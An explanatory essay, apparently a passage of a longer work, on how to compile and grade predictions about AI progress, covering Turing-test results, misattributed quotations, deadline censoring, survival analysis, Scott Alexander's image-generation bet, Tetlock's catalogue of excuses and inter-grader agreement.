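In Temtsin and colleagues' test, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, which seems to contradict Jones and Bergen's result. But the test used an older model with instructions to use formal language, and it had no time limit. Only four games ended within five minutes. The result also can't refute Turing's forecast that programming such a computer would be possible, because one successful system is enough to make the forecast true, however many others fail.

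Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested in Finnish whether judges could tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a human. They expected the model to fail, partly because Finnish is scarce in the text that models learn from. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and judges picked out the human in 17 of 36 (47 percent). ChatGPT did better than the researchers forecast, and the forecast was easy to grade because they had registered it, along with the rule for judging it, before they began.

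Turing expected 10⁹ bits of storage to be enough, and that figure has not held up so far. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion parameters, so even at one bit each it would need 405 times that much storage. ELIZA would fit easily, but interrogators identified it as a machine at least 73 percent of the time.

The earliest success that Temtsin and colleagues discuss came at a 2014 event, whose organizers cited Turing's 70 percent and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges forgiving. Turing's deadline was too early whether or not this result counts. He was off by 14 years if it does, and by about 25 if the first success came with large language models.

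Turing wrote "possible", so a defender could argue that somebody might have managed it in 2000 with enough effort. That argument is weaker because people were already trying hard. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest with a top prize of $100,000, ran from 1991 to 2019, and no program won the silver medal for fooling half the judges. Fooling half is harder than fooling the 30 percent Turing had in mind, so the contest isn't conclusive, but it makes an overlooked success less likely.

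Turing made at least two other forecasts that need their own entries, because he can look like an optimist or a pessimist depending on which forecast a compiler records. In 1950 he also believed that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Grading that forecast would require a survey of educated opinion from around 2000. In 1952, according to Temtsin and colleagues, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed his test. If Jones and Bergen's results count as a pass, a machine passed sooner than he predicted. Temtsin and colleagues don't think they count, because Jones and Bergen measured the models against chance rather than against men pretending to be women.

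### Misquoted optimists and misquoted skeptics

One of Keenable's tables opens with a quotation attributed to Marvin Minsky, predicting a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years. The journalist Brad Darrach printed it in *Life* magazine in 1970, but Minsky had good grounds for denying it. He wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". According to Muehlhauser, who traced the dispute, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined the robot exploring the moon, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

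Minsky may still have said something like the *Life* quotation. He recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that view dates from 1981. A fair entry would mark the quotation as disputed and leave it out of Minsky's score.

Minsky's score would still include a prediction that was too optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". That sentence is vaguer, but Minsky published it under his own name. A generation later, machines were still far from doing most of what people could do.

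In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". The sentence is in the present tense, in a part of the paper about the current state of the field, and he supported it with evidence such as a leading program's loss to a ten-year-old beginner. Critics have similarly treated it as a prediction that no computer would ever play good chess, and in the popular story his loss to a program in 1967 refuted it. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* mentions a June 1966 magazine piece that accurately reported him as saying that no computer could "yet" play a decent game. Dreyfus later told his critics that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

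He was right about that sentence, but the same paper contains a forecast that covers chess. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas and put chess in the one he called complex-formal, where the rules are exact but there are too many possibilities to work through. In his summary he wrote that significant progress in this area, and in everyday activities such as using language, must await "computers of an entirely different sort". He thought the only existing prototype was the human brain. A digital computer beat the world champion in 1997, so the forecast was an undershoot.

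Dreyfus has a partial defense. He was arguing mainly against programs that tried to narrow their options as people do, and he accepted that a computer could in principle calculate every line of play. The accurate entry is less damaging to him than the popular story, but it still counts against him.

Opponents' paraphrases are a particularly poor source. The AI researcher Seymour Papert wrote a hostile reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Near the start, he says Dreyfus argued that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Anyone compiling the record would have to find that argument in Dreyfus's own writing before entering it as his forecast.

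### "Cannot do this now" and "will never do this"

According to Benjamin Todd, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed easy problems in 2020 that GPT-2 couldn't solve, and GPT-3 later solved most of them. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those. In early 2025 Marcus found mistakes in ChatGPT's answers to a series of questions, including one that asked for a table of American states. Todd asked the same questions of o1, a stronger model that OpenAI offered to paying customers, and it made none of those mistakes.

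Todd's account shows how quickly an example of failure goes out of date, but it is harder to tell from it how many forecasts were wrong. "GPT-3 can't solve this" was true when Marcus wrote it, and no later model could make it false. A statement about a present limit becomes a forecast only when the speaker adds something about the future, such as a date, the word "never", or a claim that current methods won't overcome the limit.

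Marcus also made claims about methods. He concluded from GPT-2's failures that it was time to consider investing in different approaches, and from GPT-3's failures that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". A compiler should enter those conclusions and list the problems as Marcus's evidence for them. Counting each of the 15 problems as a forecast would create at least eight undershoots from a single list. The solved problems still matter because they weaken his argument.

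Marcus gives a narrower account of his claim. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that his most famous article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), was about "obstacles to general intelligence" and why scaling wouldn't be enough. Scaling means training the same kind of model with more data and computing power. About a year later, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he said a key claim of the article was that scaling alone would not bring AGI, and that he had been agnostic about how many more leaps there would be. He also conceded that the article hadn't anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work.

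On this account, GPT-4's success with the 15 problems refutes nothing. But Marcus gave this explanation after seeing the results, so it is a poor guide for a grader. He counts the success of newer training techniques in his favor because he had said that scaling alone wouldn't be enough. If progress had stopped, he could have counted that too. A grader in 2022 would have needed to write down what "scaling alone" covers and what result would show that Marcus was wrong.

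An entry also needs the right date. Marcus says the 2022 article implied that AI companies would end up in a price war, but acknowledges that he didn't spell this out until articles in 2023 and 2024. The price war therefore belongs in an entry with the later date. A compiler who extracts thousands of claims, as davegoldblatt did from Marcus's posts, has to make such decisions repeatedly.

### Vague words, safe claims and stated confidence

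Simon also predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem". Dreyfus reports that the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby praised a program for finding a proof that Ashby thought the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was a basic one about isosceles triangles, and Pappus had already published the proof around the year 300. Because people can disagree so badly about what is new, a grader has to decide beforehand what will count as "new" and "important". The test could be publication in a mathematics journal of the day.

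Two graders can test a claim for vagueness by separately writing down which event it predicts before they check what happened. If their answers differ, the claim is too vague to grade as worded. People may often disagree even when they have agreed on the categories. Segersven and Henttonen each sorted 178 short exchanges from their Turing test by the judge's main strategy, using five categories they had worked out together, and disagreed on 69.

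Some claims can't fail. Sam Altman had written that computers would within a few years be able to think, read legal documents and give medical advice. Marcus replied in 2022, "Maybe, but maybe not." He later graded this reply "Pending/still true", but it would have been true whatever happened. McCarthy's 1977 estimate that progress would take "five to 500 years" would have been wrong if the breakthroughs had come by 1982, but after that it couldn't fail until 2477. A compiler can include such an estimate and record its full range, but shouldn't give it as much credit as a forecast of a particular decade.

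Simon's 1960 prediction, like Hinton's about radiologists, was about feasibility but is easy to confuse with a claim about jobs. He wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". As Muehlhauser points out, Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as some manual work in rough surroundings and some face-to-face service. Employment figures for 1980 therefore can't show that he was wrong. He was wrong because machines in 1980 fell far short of being able to do all the work a person could do.

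Most speakers express confidence in words. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. This estimate was conditional on it happening within a hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. In 1965 he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that a machine far beyond any human mind would exist before the end of the century.

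The event Good called "more probable than not" didn't happen, but his score depends on the number a grader assigns to that phrase. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If "more probable than not" means 55 percent, Good's score is 0.55² ≈ 0.30. If it means 75 percent, his score is 0.75² ≈ 0.56, nearly twice as bad. The compiler should fix a number for each phrase in advance, use it for everyone, and also publish the scores under a second set of numbers. The compiler should also keep probabilities supplied by the grader separate from those the forecasters stated.

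Context can make even a plain "I believe" hard to convert into an entry. In Jack Copeland's introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, Turing's friend Robin Gandy recalls that Turing intended the paper more as propaganda than as philosophy, so Turing may have been less sure than he sounded.

### When to leave a claim out

A compiler should exclude a statement if it says nothing about the future, if no outcome could make it false, or if graders who have read the context still can't agree on what it predicts. The compiler should also leave disputed quotations out of the scored record unless someone finds the original. A missing deadline is not enough reason to exclude a statement, because a claim that something will never happen can still turn out wrong. The decision should not depend on whether the speaker turned out to be right, because it is easy to judge vague wording more strictly when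 a forecast has failed than when it has come true.

Exclusions can change the result a great deal. Suppose a compiler collects 200 statements, excludes 80 and grades 120, of which 40 are overshoots. The published overshoot rate is 33 percent. The rate for all 200 statements would be 20 percent if none of the excluded ones were overshoots, and 60 percent if all of them were. A reader who sees only the 33 percent can't tell how much that figure depends on the compiler's judgment.

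Exclusions may also affect one side more than the other. Optimists often promise a particular thing by a particular year, while skeptics often describe what current systems get wrong, so a rule against present-tense claims will remove more of the skeptics' statements even if the compiler applies it honestly. The compiler should publish the excluded statements and the number of exclusions for each reason and each group of speakers, so that someone with a different rule can grade them.

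## Predictions with no deadline or an unexpired one

A compiler can be unable to grade even a precise, accurately quoted claim because events haven't settled it yet. How soon they can settle it depends on the form of the claim, and optimists and skeptics tend to use different forms.

| Claim | When it can come true | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will do X by 2030" | On any day up to the end of 2030 | Only when 2030 ends |
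| "AI will not do X by 2030" | Only when 2030 ends | On any day up to then |
| "AI will never do X" | At no time | On any day |
| "AI will do X eventually" | On any day | At no time |

Suppose one person predicts that AI will do X by the end of 2030, and another predicts that it won't. If AI does X in 2024, the first person is right and the second is wrong as of that day. If AI doesn't do X, neither prediction can be settled until 2030 ends. Until the deadline, the only results a record can include are successes for optimists and failures for doubters.

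### Fifty tasks and two forecasters

Suppose that in 2020 an optimist predicts that AI will do each of 50 tasks by the end of 2030, and a doubter predicts that it won't do any of them. By the end of 2026, AI has done 15. If we count only the settled predictions, the optimist was right 15 times out of 15 and the doubter 0 times out of 15.

The optimist would have that perfect score even if AI never did another task, in which case the final count would be 15 out of 50 for the optimist and 35 for the doubter. If AI does ten more tasks by the end of 2030, each finishes with 25. In 2026, a compiler can conclude only that the optimist will end up with between 15 and 50 right answers, and the doubter with between 0 and 35.

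After 2030, a compiler who collects expired, unmet deadlines, as Keenable did, makes the opposite mistake. The list will include the optimist's 25 failures but omit the doubter's 25.

### Early answers on forecasting platforms

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, showed that this effect can make even a perfect forecaster look bad. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events, each with a deadline, and a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each would happen by then. He checked the forecaster's calibration, meaning the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, at ten points in time. Until every deadline had passed, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had said, because the record left out events that were still open.

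Lehmann found the same distortion in 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had settled by August 2024. Only 35 had a scheduled date later than that. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The shift is small because so few questions had distant dates, and a collection of long-range AI forecasts would have many more.

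Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, ran into this problem with 41 questions that asked when some AI development would happen. Seven had answers, and in six of those the event had come earlier than forecasters expected. Across all 41 questions, including the open ones, forecasters had given 11 events at least a 25 percent chance of happening by the time of the analysis. Even the lowest chance in each of Dillon's probability bands implied that about six of the 11 should have happened, but only four had. Counting the open questions turned apparently strong evidence that forecasters expected AI developments too late into weak evidence that they expected them too early. The evidence is very weak because commenters thought one more of the 11 should already have counted as having happened.

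The same flaw gives away answers when researchers test AI systems on old questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that if a grader already has the answer to whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes, since a no can't be confirmed until then. Other questions give away a no. If someone had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a grader with an answer in 2025 could only have had a no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that events had settled at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one test set, and at least 10 percent in another, before their deadlines.

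### The reward for predicting early success

People may also change their forecasts because early success brings early credit. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a scoring rule that rewarded this. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website, averaged a person's Brier scores over the time a question was open. Suppose a question runs for a year and asks about an event that has a 10 percent chance of happening in two weeks and otherwise won't happen. If the event happens, the question closes, and the first two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they determine only 2/52 of it.

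A forecaster who says p for two weeks and then 0 can expect this score, where lower is better:

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The score is lowest when p is about 0.74, so someone who believes the chance is 10 percent does best by saying 74 percent. Some forecasters openly think this way. One of the best performers on another site wrote about a question that would probably take five years to come out as no, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

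Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, proved that even a sound scoring rule rewards exaggeration if forecasters prefer credit sooner and get it as soon as the event happens. After removing any Metaculus questions that could still have been open, they compared questions about events with a scheduled date, such as an election result, with questions about events that could happen on any day before a deadline. Events that forecasters gave a 25 percent chance happened 23.2 percent of the time in the first group and 17.1 percent of the time in the second. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters with themselves.

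They attribute the gap to impatience for points, but forecasters who honestly believed that the world changes faster than it does would produce the same pattern. They reply that forecasts tended to be too low on a few questions about whether something would *not* happen. That counts against a general bias toward yes, but it doesn't rule out an honest overestimate of change, because people who expect too much change will also underestimate the chance that something won't happen. Also, only about 3 percent of the forecasts on questions with open timing were about AI.

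Whatever its cause, the exaggeration is the opposite of the distortion in Lehmann's simulation. Counting early answers makes forecasters look too cautious, so a careless compiler could miss that their forecasts were too high. Hoga and Lehmann expect the same incentive to affect public commentators, who look insightful as soon as a prediction comes true. A skeptic who predicts that something won't happen by 2035 has to wait until then to get credit.

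### Waiting for the deadline, and checking at fixed ages

The simplest remedy is to grade a prediction only once its deadline has passed. The compiler sets aside all other predictions, including those that have already come true or failed. In the fifty-task example, a compiler in 2026 would set aside all 100 claims, even though events have already settled 30 of them. Grading those 30 would add only successes for the optimist and failures for the doubter.

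This remedy works only if somebody checks each prediction when it falls due. Someone who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions told Dillon of a plan to settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later this hadn't happened. If overdue questions are mostly ones where nothing happened, leaving them out brings the bias back. Waiting also overrepresents short-term predictions, as lists of failed predictions do, and the accuracy of short-term predictions may be a poor guide to the accuracy of predictions about 2040.

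Claims that AI will "never" do something have no deadline, so this method would always leave them out. A compiler can include them by checking every claim at fixed ages, such as 5, 10 and 20 years after the speaker made it, and recording whether AI had done the thing by then. A claim should enter the results only when it reaches one of these ages, even if AI has already proved it wrong. If someone said "never" in 2023 and AI did it in 2024, the claim joins the five-year results in 2028, together with the other claims from 2023. If AI still hasn't done the thing after ten years, the claim should be labelled "still standing after ten years", not "right". Likewise, a 2020 claim that AI will do something by 2040 isn't wrong if AI hasn't done it by 2030.

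Speakers can make these checks more informative. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) recommends that a claim about 2040 come with measurable signs to expect by 2028, 2032 and 2036. Lehmann would prefer a probability for each year, which a grader could check at any time. Comparing claims of the same age assumes that ten years of progress in the 1970s tested a skeptic's claim as severely as ten years in the 2010s, so the compiler should also show the results by decade.

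### How long claims survive

Fixed checkpoints ignore whatever happens between them. Medical researchers have a method that uses all the information, because they often need to estimate how long patients live while some patients are still alive. They call a patient whose outcome is still unknown "censored". An open prediction is the same kind of case. The usual method, Kaplan–Meier, estimates the share of patients, or claims, that survive beyond time t:

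S(t) = (n₁ − d₁)/n₁ × (n₂ − d₂)/n₂ × … × (nₖ − dₖ)/nₖ

Each time up to t at which at least one claim failed has its own fraction. In that fraction, n is the number of claims that had lasted that long and were still under observation, and d is the number that failed at that time. An open claim counts in n only up to its present age.

Suppose a record contains ten claims that AI will never do something. Four turned out to be wrong, after 2, 3, 5 and 8 years. The other six have not been proved wrong, and are 1, 4, 4, 6, 9 and 10 years old.

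| Years after the claim | Claims under observation (n) | Refuted (d) | Fraction surviving | Estimated share still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 78% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 62% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 41% |

A compiler who looked only at settled claims would conclude that every skeptic was wrong, while one who counted every open claim as correct would put the skeptics' success rate at 60 percent. Based on the table, about 41 percent of the skeptics' claims last more than eight years, but this estimate is rough because only three claims remain at that point.

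The method's two main assumptions are that censored cases have the same prospects as cases still under observation, and that the date of joining the study makes no difference. *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials* describes both as they apply to patients. For AI claims, the date probably matters. If progress is speeding up, a claim made in 2022 that AI will "never" do something will fail sooner than one made in 1982, but only the older claims have lasted long enough to supply the later rows of the table. A separate estimate for each decade would help, but would leave fewer claims in each. Claims also tend to fall together, since one new model can refute several at once, so ten claims are weaker evidence than ten unrelated patients.

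The compiler also has to collect claims regardless of whether AI has refuted them. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) explain in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* that, early in an epidemic, a researcher who has data only on people who have died will underestimate the time from symptoms to death, because people who die more slowly aren't in the data yet. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* reports a similar bias in early COVID-19 data, which made the average incubation period look like 3.49 days, against 4.69 after correction. A collection of famous refuted claims about what AI can't do will likewise make skeptics' claims seem to fail faster than they do.

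A compiler can also calculate how late optimists' promises come true by measuring the time from each missed deadline to the event. Promises that remain unmet have to stay in the calculation as censored cases, because averaging only those that eventually came true would understate how late the optimists were.

Survival analysis describes how long claims last, but it doesn't measure the skill of the people who made them. Lehmann notes that forecasts can concern completely unrelated events, whereas patients in a study belong to one population. Someone who says AI will never do easy tasks will have a worse survival curve than someone who says this about hard ones, even if both misjudge AI equally.

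### Asking for a date

If the speaker is alive, the compiler can ask for a date. A claim that AI will "eventually" do something becomes gradable if the speaker names a year, and a claim that it will "never" do so becomes gradable if the speaker gives the chance of it happening within 10 and 20 years. A speaker answering in 2026 about a claim from 2020 knows what happened in between, so the answer may not reflect the original belief and should be a new entry, like any revised forecast. If the speaker doesn't answer, the claim stays without a deadline, because a deadline chosen by the compiler would be the compiler's prediction.

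Hoga and Lehmann suggest asking forecasters whether something will happen by a fixed date and giving nobody credit until then, even if it happens early. They prefer this to three alternatives. Larger rewards for later answers would work only if the organizer knew how impatient each forecaster was. Removing rewards would also remove the reason to be accurate, and correcting forecasts afterward would require knowing exactly how people distort them. One weakness of their approach is that nobody can stop the public from applauding a commentator whose prediction comes true early.

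### When lateness counts as a miss

People whose predictions fail often say that they were wrong only about the timing, an excuse that the psychologist Philip Tetlock documented among political experts. Optimists can use it when something comes later than they promised, and doubters when it comes sooner than they thought possible. Keenable rejects the excuse altogether, arguing that a later arrival doesn't make the original deadline correct. The rule is clear, but it treats a promise kept a month late the same as Simon's chess forecast, which came true 30 years late.

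Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a rule that allows for near misses in both directions. A forecast was a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. If someone in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, any year from 1997 to 2003 counted. If a forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins used that range. Applied to forecasts already discussed, the rule gives mixed results:

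| Forecast | Years that count as a success | When it happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be chess champion within ten years | 1964–1970 | 1997 | Overshoot |
| Turing, 1950: a machine will do well at the imitation game in about fifty years | 1985–2015 | 2014 if the Eugene Goostman chatbot counts, about 2025 if not | Success or overshoot |
| Researchers, 2016: AI will write simple sorting programs around 2026 | 2023–2029 | 2021 | Undershoot |

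For a claim with "by" in it, the allowance matters on only one side of the deadline. Someone who said in 2020 that AI would do a task by the end of 2030 is right if it happens in 2022, and needs the allowance only if it happens in the three years after 2030. Someone who said AI would not do it by then needs the allowance only if AI does it in the last three years before the deadline. In the fifty-task example, suppose that 7 of the 25 tasks AI did by the deadline came in the last three years before it, and that AI did 6 more in the three years after it. The allowance raises the optimist's score from 25 to 31 and the doubter's from 25 to 32. Giving it only to the optimist would create a lead of six between two people who had been tied. Claims of "never" or "eventually" have no horizon, so they get no allowance.

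The allowance also delays the grading. A prediction of "by 2030" can be graded a success early but can't be graded a failure until the end of 2033, so grading the whole group has to wait until then. Because the allowance grows with the horizon, a thirty-year forecast gets an 18-year window, while a promise for six months from now gets less than two months' grace. Publishing how early or late each event came, alongside the strict and lenient verdicts, lets readers apply their own standard.

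Some evidence suggests that predicting whether something will happen and predicting when are separate skills. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared technology forecasts made by different methods. According to New Space Economy, expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, but forecasts based on numerical trends were better on timing. This supports recording the event and its date separately. It doesn't support giving full credit for anything that eventually happens, because a forecaster could then never be wrong about a feasible technology.

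The futurist Ray Kurzweil's grades for his own predictions show how much the allowance for near misses can matter. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that he later graded 108 of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009. He called 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they came true within a few years of 2009. Counting those 13 as correct raises his success rate from 82 to 94 percent. A grader who does so should also count as correct a skeptic's 1999 prediction that something wouldn't happen by 2009, if it happened in 2007.

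## Judging outcomes and scoring forecasts

Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions, so he decided which misses were close enough to count as correct. Forecasters have a reason to grade themselves generously, and their critics have a reason to grade them harshly. Criteria written in advance limit this bias, but people can still read the same criteria differently, as happened in a 2022 bet about image generators.

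### Scott Alexander's bet

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things a user asked for, but it often combined them wrongly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected newer models to fix this soon. A reader called Vitor thought a real solution would be about as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on five prompts, which involved a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, a raven with a key in its mouth, a fox wearing lipstick, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

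Alexander's bet on AI image generation had much more precise terms than most predictions about AI. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one image was "correct in every particular". If he and his opponent disagreed, the writer known as Gwern would decide.

After three months, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. He thought Google's model Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Imagen would not generate people, so the prompts asked for robots instead. Alexander accepted the basketball robot, which wore a little hat, as a farmer because the switch to robots had made that prompt harder.

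Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its workers to judge the same images. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because the bell looked like a globe and might not have been attached. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. By that count Imagen had satisfied one prompt, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

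Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, repeated the exercise with newer models and five raters. Chen, who runs Surge AI, found that DALL-E 3 satisfied two prompts and Midjourney none. In late 2024 the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five. Alexander, apparently looking at the same images, gave it three because he saw no lipstick on the fox, and he let the bet continue. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, GPT-4o satisfied all five prompts on June 1, 2025, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

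| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts satisfied, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI, ten raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen, five raters | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong post | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander | 5 |

Alexander was right about the bet but claimed victory too early. Gary Marcus (2022) objected to the test itself in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*. He complained that five prompts were too few, that Alexander had tried several models and relied on the best, and that no student gets ten tries at every exam question. Vitor agreed about the ten tries, saying in a comment on Marcus's newsletter that he had realized soon after making the bet that taking the best image made the AI's job too easy.

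Suppose a model has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting each image right. It then has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success in ten tries, and about a 77 percent chance of satisfying three or more of the five prompts. The bet could therefore show that a model sometimes follows such prompts, but it was a weak test of whether it does so reliably.

After the 2025 result, Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet. Alexander had described it as a bet about whether AI would master "compositionality", the ability to combine parts correctly, but Marcus denied that the win showed it had. The prompts had been public for three years, so they might have entered the models' training data. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row to draw a line of five characters that Marcus described, including a three-headed bear. Alexander had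 himself reported a failure on a harder prompt.

A fair record would score the bet for Alexander and against Vitor, and would leave "mastery" ungraded because nobody had defined it. Marcus also predicted that failures like these would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. To grade that prediction, someone needs to decide now who will search and for how long. Marcus found half a dozen in under an hour, which could serve as a standard.

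### How experts explain away failed forecasts

Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. He typically asked for the chances of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. He also recorded what the experts said when they were wrong. In a review of the book, LeCompte lists seven kinds of excuse. People who forecast AI can make all of the same excuses, and graders can draw a rule from each.

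| Excuse | How it might sound about AI | Grading rule |
|---|---|---|
| The test was unsound | "With better prompting it would have passed" | Void a forecast only if a condition in its original wording failed |
| Something unexpected intervened | "A chip shortage slowed everyone down" | Count the miss, because a forecast should allow for surprises |
| It was a close call | "I said 90 percent and it scored 88" | Count the miss and publish the gap |
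| Only the timing was wrong | "It's still coming" | Grade against the original date and enter any new date separately |
| Nobody could have known | "The field is unpredictable" | Count the miss, because the forecaster could have stated less confidence |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn too early than too late" | Score accuracy alone and leave the cost of errors to another debate |
| It was bad luck | "I gave it 10 percent, and it happened" | Judge the forecaster's whole series, never one result |

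Some of the excuses are occasionally true. A person who gives 90 percent to ten independent events should expect to be wrong about one of them. But Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts often called their own failures near misses and almost never asked for the same allowance for rivals.

Tetlock tested whether giving partial credit for near misses would change his results. He had divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt them all. Foxes forecast better. Partial credit helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses, but only implausibly large credits closed the gap. Someone compiling a record of AI predictions can run the same check by rescoring it under a lenient rule and seeing whether the ranking changes.

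The "right mistake" is the hardest excuse to answer because it may be a good argument about policy. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, a chapter excerpted by Barnes & Noble, Tetlock describes supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq who admitted overestimating Saddam Hussein's weapons but thought the error was prudent. People who warn that dangerous AI may come early can make the same argument. They may be right to prepare for that possibility, but if it doesn't happen, a forecast that it was the most likely case was still wrong.

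Hindsight bias also distorts grading. Tetlock found that once the experts knew the outcome, they remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' as less accurate. Working from a forecaster's exact words removes that error, but graders who know the outcome can still read a vague sentence as having predicted it.

### Blind graders and agreement

One remedy is to have someone who hasn't seen the prediction describe the outcome. Surge AI tried this by showing people Imagen's pictures and asking them to guess the prompts. Nobody guessed that the fox was meant to be wearing lipstick, or that the robot with the basketball was meant to be a farmer in a cathedral. Chen did the same with two of DALL-E 3's near misses. People described one as a fox in lipstick floating beside an astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but people saw a cherry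 or a tongue where the lipstick should have been.

The same division of labor would work for Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast. One person could collect the best studies of how accurately software read scans in 2021, without being told what Hinton had said, and another could compare the findings with his words. Graders should also work without the speakers' names where possible. They will recognize famous quotations, so hiding names works best for obscure entries.

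Every entry also needs two graders who reach their verdicts separately. The percentage of entries on which they agree can flatter them, because two people who both answer "didn't happen" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of entries on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

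Alexander and Surge AI's raters graded Imagen on the same five prompts. Alexander passed three (60 percent) and the raters, by majority, passed one (20 percent). They agreed on the cat, the raven and the fox, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.60. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.2 for passes plus 0.4 × 0.8 for failures, or 0.44. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.29. That is poor agreement for criteria that both sides had in writing, although five prompts give only a rough estimate.

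Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. Suppose two graders judge the same 100 predictions, and each marks five as having come true, with no overlap between their choices. They agree on 90 percent of the predictions, but chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement. Kappa is therefore slightly below zero, and the graders have shown no shared ability to recognize a prediction that came true.

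A low kappa usually means the criteria need rewriting. The compiler should publish the kappa calculated before the graders discussed their differences, and a third person should settle the remaining disputes. A high kappa shows only that the graders agree, since they may share the same mistake.

### AI models as graders

Language models can grade thousands of entries cheaply. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) distinguishes grading from forecasting. A grader has to find out whether something happened, which is closer to checking a fact than to estimating a probability, so a model that forecasts badly could still grade well.

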